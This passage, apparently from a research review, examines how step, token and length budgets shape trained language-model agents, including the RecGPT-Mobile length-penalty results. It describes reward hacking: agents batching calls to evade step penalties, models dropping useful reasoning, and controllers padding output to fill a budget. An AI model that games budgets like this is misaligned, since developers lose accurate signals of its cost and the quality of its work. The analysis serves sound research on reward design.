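When the budget was 10 steps, the three agents with budget-dependent rewards made about 1.9 calls per step, enough for 19 calls within the budget. When it was 32 steps, they made 1.5 to 1.6 per step. The agent trained on task reward alone made about one call per step at every budget, so it could make only about ten calls in 10 steps.

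All the agents had the same prompt, so the difference between them must come from the reward. However, much of that difference arose because training on task reward alone had reduced batching below the untrained model's level. The averages also include only attempts that ended within the budget. With a ten-step budget, attempts in which the agent batched its calls are more likely to be included, which could exaggerate the response to a tight budget.

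The prompt asked for some of this behavior, so not all of it is evasion. Under the prompt's rules, a block of code counts as one step, and the agent is told to group calls that don't depend on each other's results. But the general instructions also tell it to write small chunks of code and make sure everything works before it changes anything irreversibly. An agent that reads ten calendar entries in one block is following both instructions. If it looks up a contact called Alex and messages the first match in the same block, it saves a step but loses the chance to notice, before sending the message, that there are two people called Alex.

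Whether grouping calls saves anything depends on the reason for the limit. Using fewer turns can save computation and waiting time, because the model has to run again for every turn. But if the developer pays for each API call, 19 calls cost the same in ten steps as in 19. Lamb and colleagues count every call in their API-call budgets, and they explain in the prompt that grouping calls won't help. For the agents with step budgets, they report calls per step but not total calls or tokens, so their figures don't show whether total spending or computation fell.

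A step budget doesn't count reasoning tokens, so an agent could also think for longer before each step. Lamb and colleagues capped reasoning separately, at 768 tokens for the larger model and 512 for the smaller one.

In the gridworld BabyAI, an agent can group several moves into one turn, but this is risky because it sees nothing until all of them have run. If the harness doesn't recognize one of the moves, it cancels the whole group and still counts the turn. The agent therefore has to decide how far ahead it can safely plan. *Long-MDR* bans multiple tool calls in one turn, which entirely prevents agents from using grouping to avoid the penalty but also rules out harmless grouping.

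A token count can also hide computation. With a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoner, Xia and colleagues' method used 38% to 64% fewer tokens across five tests than the reasoner alone, even counting the tokens of the controller model that the method adds. Their estimate of the computation fell by only about 1%, because the controller is more than twice the size of the reasoner and needs more computation for each token. With the 7- and 8-billion-parameter reasoners, the estimate fell by about 26%. Here the computation moved to the controller because of the system's design, not because of anything the agent learned, but a developer who tracked only tokens would miss the shift in either case.

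### Leaving out useful reasoning

The RecGPT-Mobile Team's *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that a length penalty can remove useful work. The team, at Alibaba, trained a model to predict a shopper's next search from recent clicks, searches and purchases. The model writes brief reasoning and then one search query, so the task takes a single turn. The quality score combines the query's similarity to the shopper's actual search, its support in the shopper's behavior, and an assessment by a second model that isn't given the length of the reasoning.

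The team compared six rewards, training the same starting model for the same length of time with each. Invalid outputs in the table include empty queries and queries that name products or brands with no basis in the shopper's behavior.

| Reward | Query quality | Invalid outputs | Outputs with visible reasoning | Median reasoning length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline model | 65.5% | 8.5% | 92.0% | 52 tokens |
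| Quality only | 73.2% | 3.6% | 97.0% | 62 tokens |
| Length penalty on every output | 64.8% | 10.5% | 0.2% | 0 tokens |
| Penalty only on good outputs over a fixed limit | 74.0% | 3.0% | 97.4% | 42 tokens |
| The same, with a limit for each input | 75.2% | 2.7% | 97.0% | 24 tokens |
| The same, with a weight adjusted in training | 75.7% | 2.6% | 97.6% | 20 tokens |
| Penalty multiplied by quality, with a ranking check | 78.6% | 1.6% | 98.5% | 14 tokens |

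When the penalty applied to every output, the model stopped reasoning almost entirely and lost all the quality it would have gained from training. The run without a length penalty was otherwise similar, so the penalty is very likely the cause. The team reports only one run for each reward, but the 8.4-percentage-point gap in quality is large.

Before the damage appeared, the same run had reached 72.8% quality with a median of only 6 tokens of reasoning. A developer who stopped there would have concluded that the penalty removed about 90% of the reasoning with almost no loss of quality. With further training, the model kept responding to the penalty after it had no more unnecessary text to cut.

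The damage would not have been obvious from the queries themselves either, because they were fluent but had little to do with the shopper. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judge scored their wording at 0.806, up from 0.764 after training on quality alone. Its score for how well the shopper's behavior supported the query fell from 0.762 to 0.388, and its score for logic from 0.744 to 0.398.

Before its reasoning disappeared, the model went through a stage of writing a single reasoning token. The team checked whether that token held a compressed version of the longer text. Deleting it lowered quality by 11 percentage points, but replacing it with a shuffled token made almost no difference. The token mainly marked where the answer should begin. A rule that only checks whether reasoning is present, such as the deduction for missing reasoning in *RUBAS*, might therefore accept a token with no useful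 content.

Much of the original reasoning was unnecessary. In a separate test, RecGPT-Mobile gave a model reasoning written in advance and used a standard measure of word overlap to score how closely the model's query matched the shopper's real search. The score was 0.228 without reasoning, 0.315 with only the relevant evidence from the shopper's behavior, and 0.310 with the full five-part reasoning. The full reasoning raised the score by 0.023 when the behavior pointed directly to one search and by 0.087 when it suggested several, a difference that a uniform length penalty ignores.

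Most of the recovery came from the change in the fourth row of the table, which applies the penalty only to outputs that pass a quality threshold and exceed a fixed limit. A poor output can no longer make up for its low quality by being short. Because the team introduced the threshold and the limit together, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

In the final version, an output with quality *Q* and *L* tokens of reasoning has its reward reduced to

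$$R = Q \cdot e^{-\lambda C}, \qquad C = \frac{\max(0,\; L - B)}{B}$$

if it passes the quality threshold. Here *B* is the limit for that input, which the team sets from the shorter good outputs in the same group, and λ is the penalty weight. Suppose λ is 0.5 and an output with a quality of 0.8 is twice as long as the limit. Its reward falls to 0.49, below that of a 0.6-quality output within the limit. The ranking check is meant to prevent such reversals. It weakens the length penalty when one output is clearly better than another, and if that isn't enough, it scores the group on quality alone.

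For an agent, the equivalent of this lost reasoning might be reading one fewer file or skipping a test before submitting. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* doesn't examine this possibility. Its remedy also depends on a reliable quality score. A coding agent's tests can provide one for the patch, but the developer can't tell from them whether the agent checked its work or was lucky.

### Using up the budget on failed attempts

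A penalty for stopping early can instead encourage padding. Under Xia and colleagues' reward, a wrong answer scores highest when the controller has used almost exactly its whole budget, so a stuck controller can raise its score by generating more text, whether or not the text is useful.

This matters most when every attempt in a group fails. Suppose eight attempts with a budget of 10,000 tokens all give wrong answers, four after 2,000 tokens and four after 9,500. The short attempts score −0.4 and the long ones 0, so the long ones have an advantage of +0.2 and training makes them more likely. An ordinary overrun penalty never rewards an attempt for being longer. Here the controller can learn to persist on hard problems, as intended, but it can equally learn to fill the budget with text.

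Some of the results are consistent with this. With the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoner, accuracy fell slightly at very large budgets on AIME and on GPQA, a set of science questions. On GPQA, the share of moves in which the controller tried a new approach rose from 25% to 42% as the budget tripled. Xia and colleagues attribute the drop to these moves, which the small reasoner couldn't follow through coherently. But the controller had already learned from examples to use more when it had a larger budget, so the reward may not be the cause.

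The RecGPT-Mobile team rejected an exact target length because a model could reach it by repeating itself. Their penalty applies only above the limit, and only to outputs that are already good. A similar reward for the controller would penalize overspending on correct answers and give every wrong answer 0:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \alpha \min(b,\, 0) & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

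Wrong answers would then score the same whether the controller quit early or used up the budget. With α at 0.5, a correct answer would score at least 0.5 even at twice the budget, so continuing would never score worse than giving up. But the controller would have no incentive to save tokens on problems it can't solve, and it might still learn to stop early if correct answers in training tend to be short. Xia and colleagues didn't test this version.
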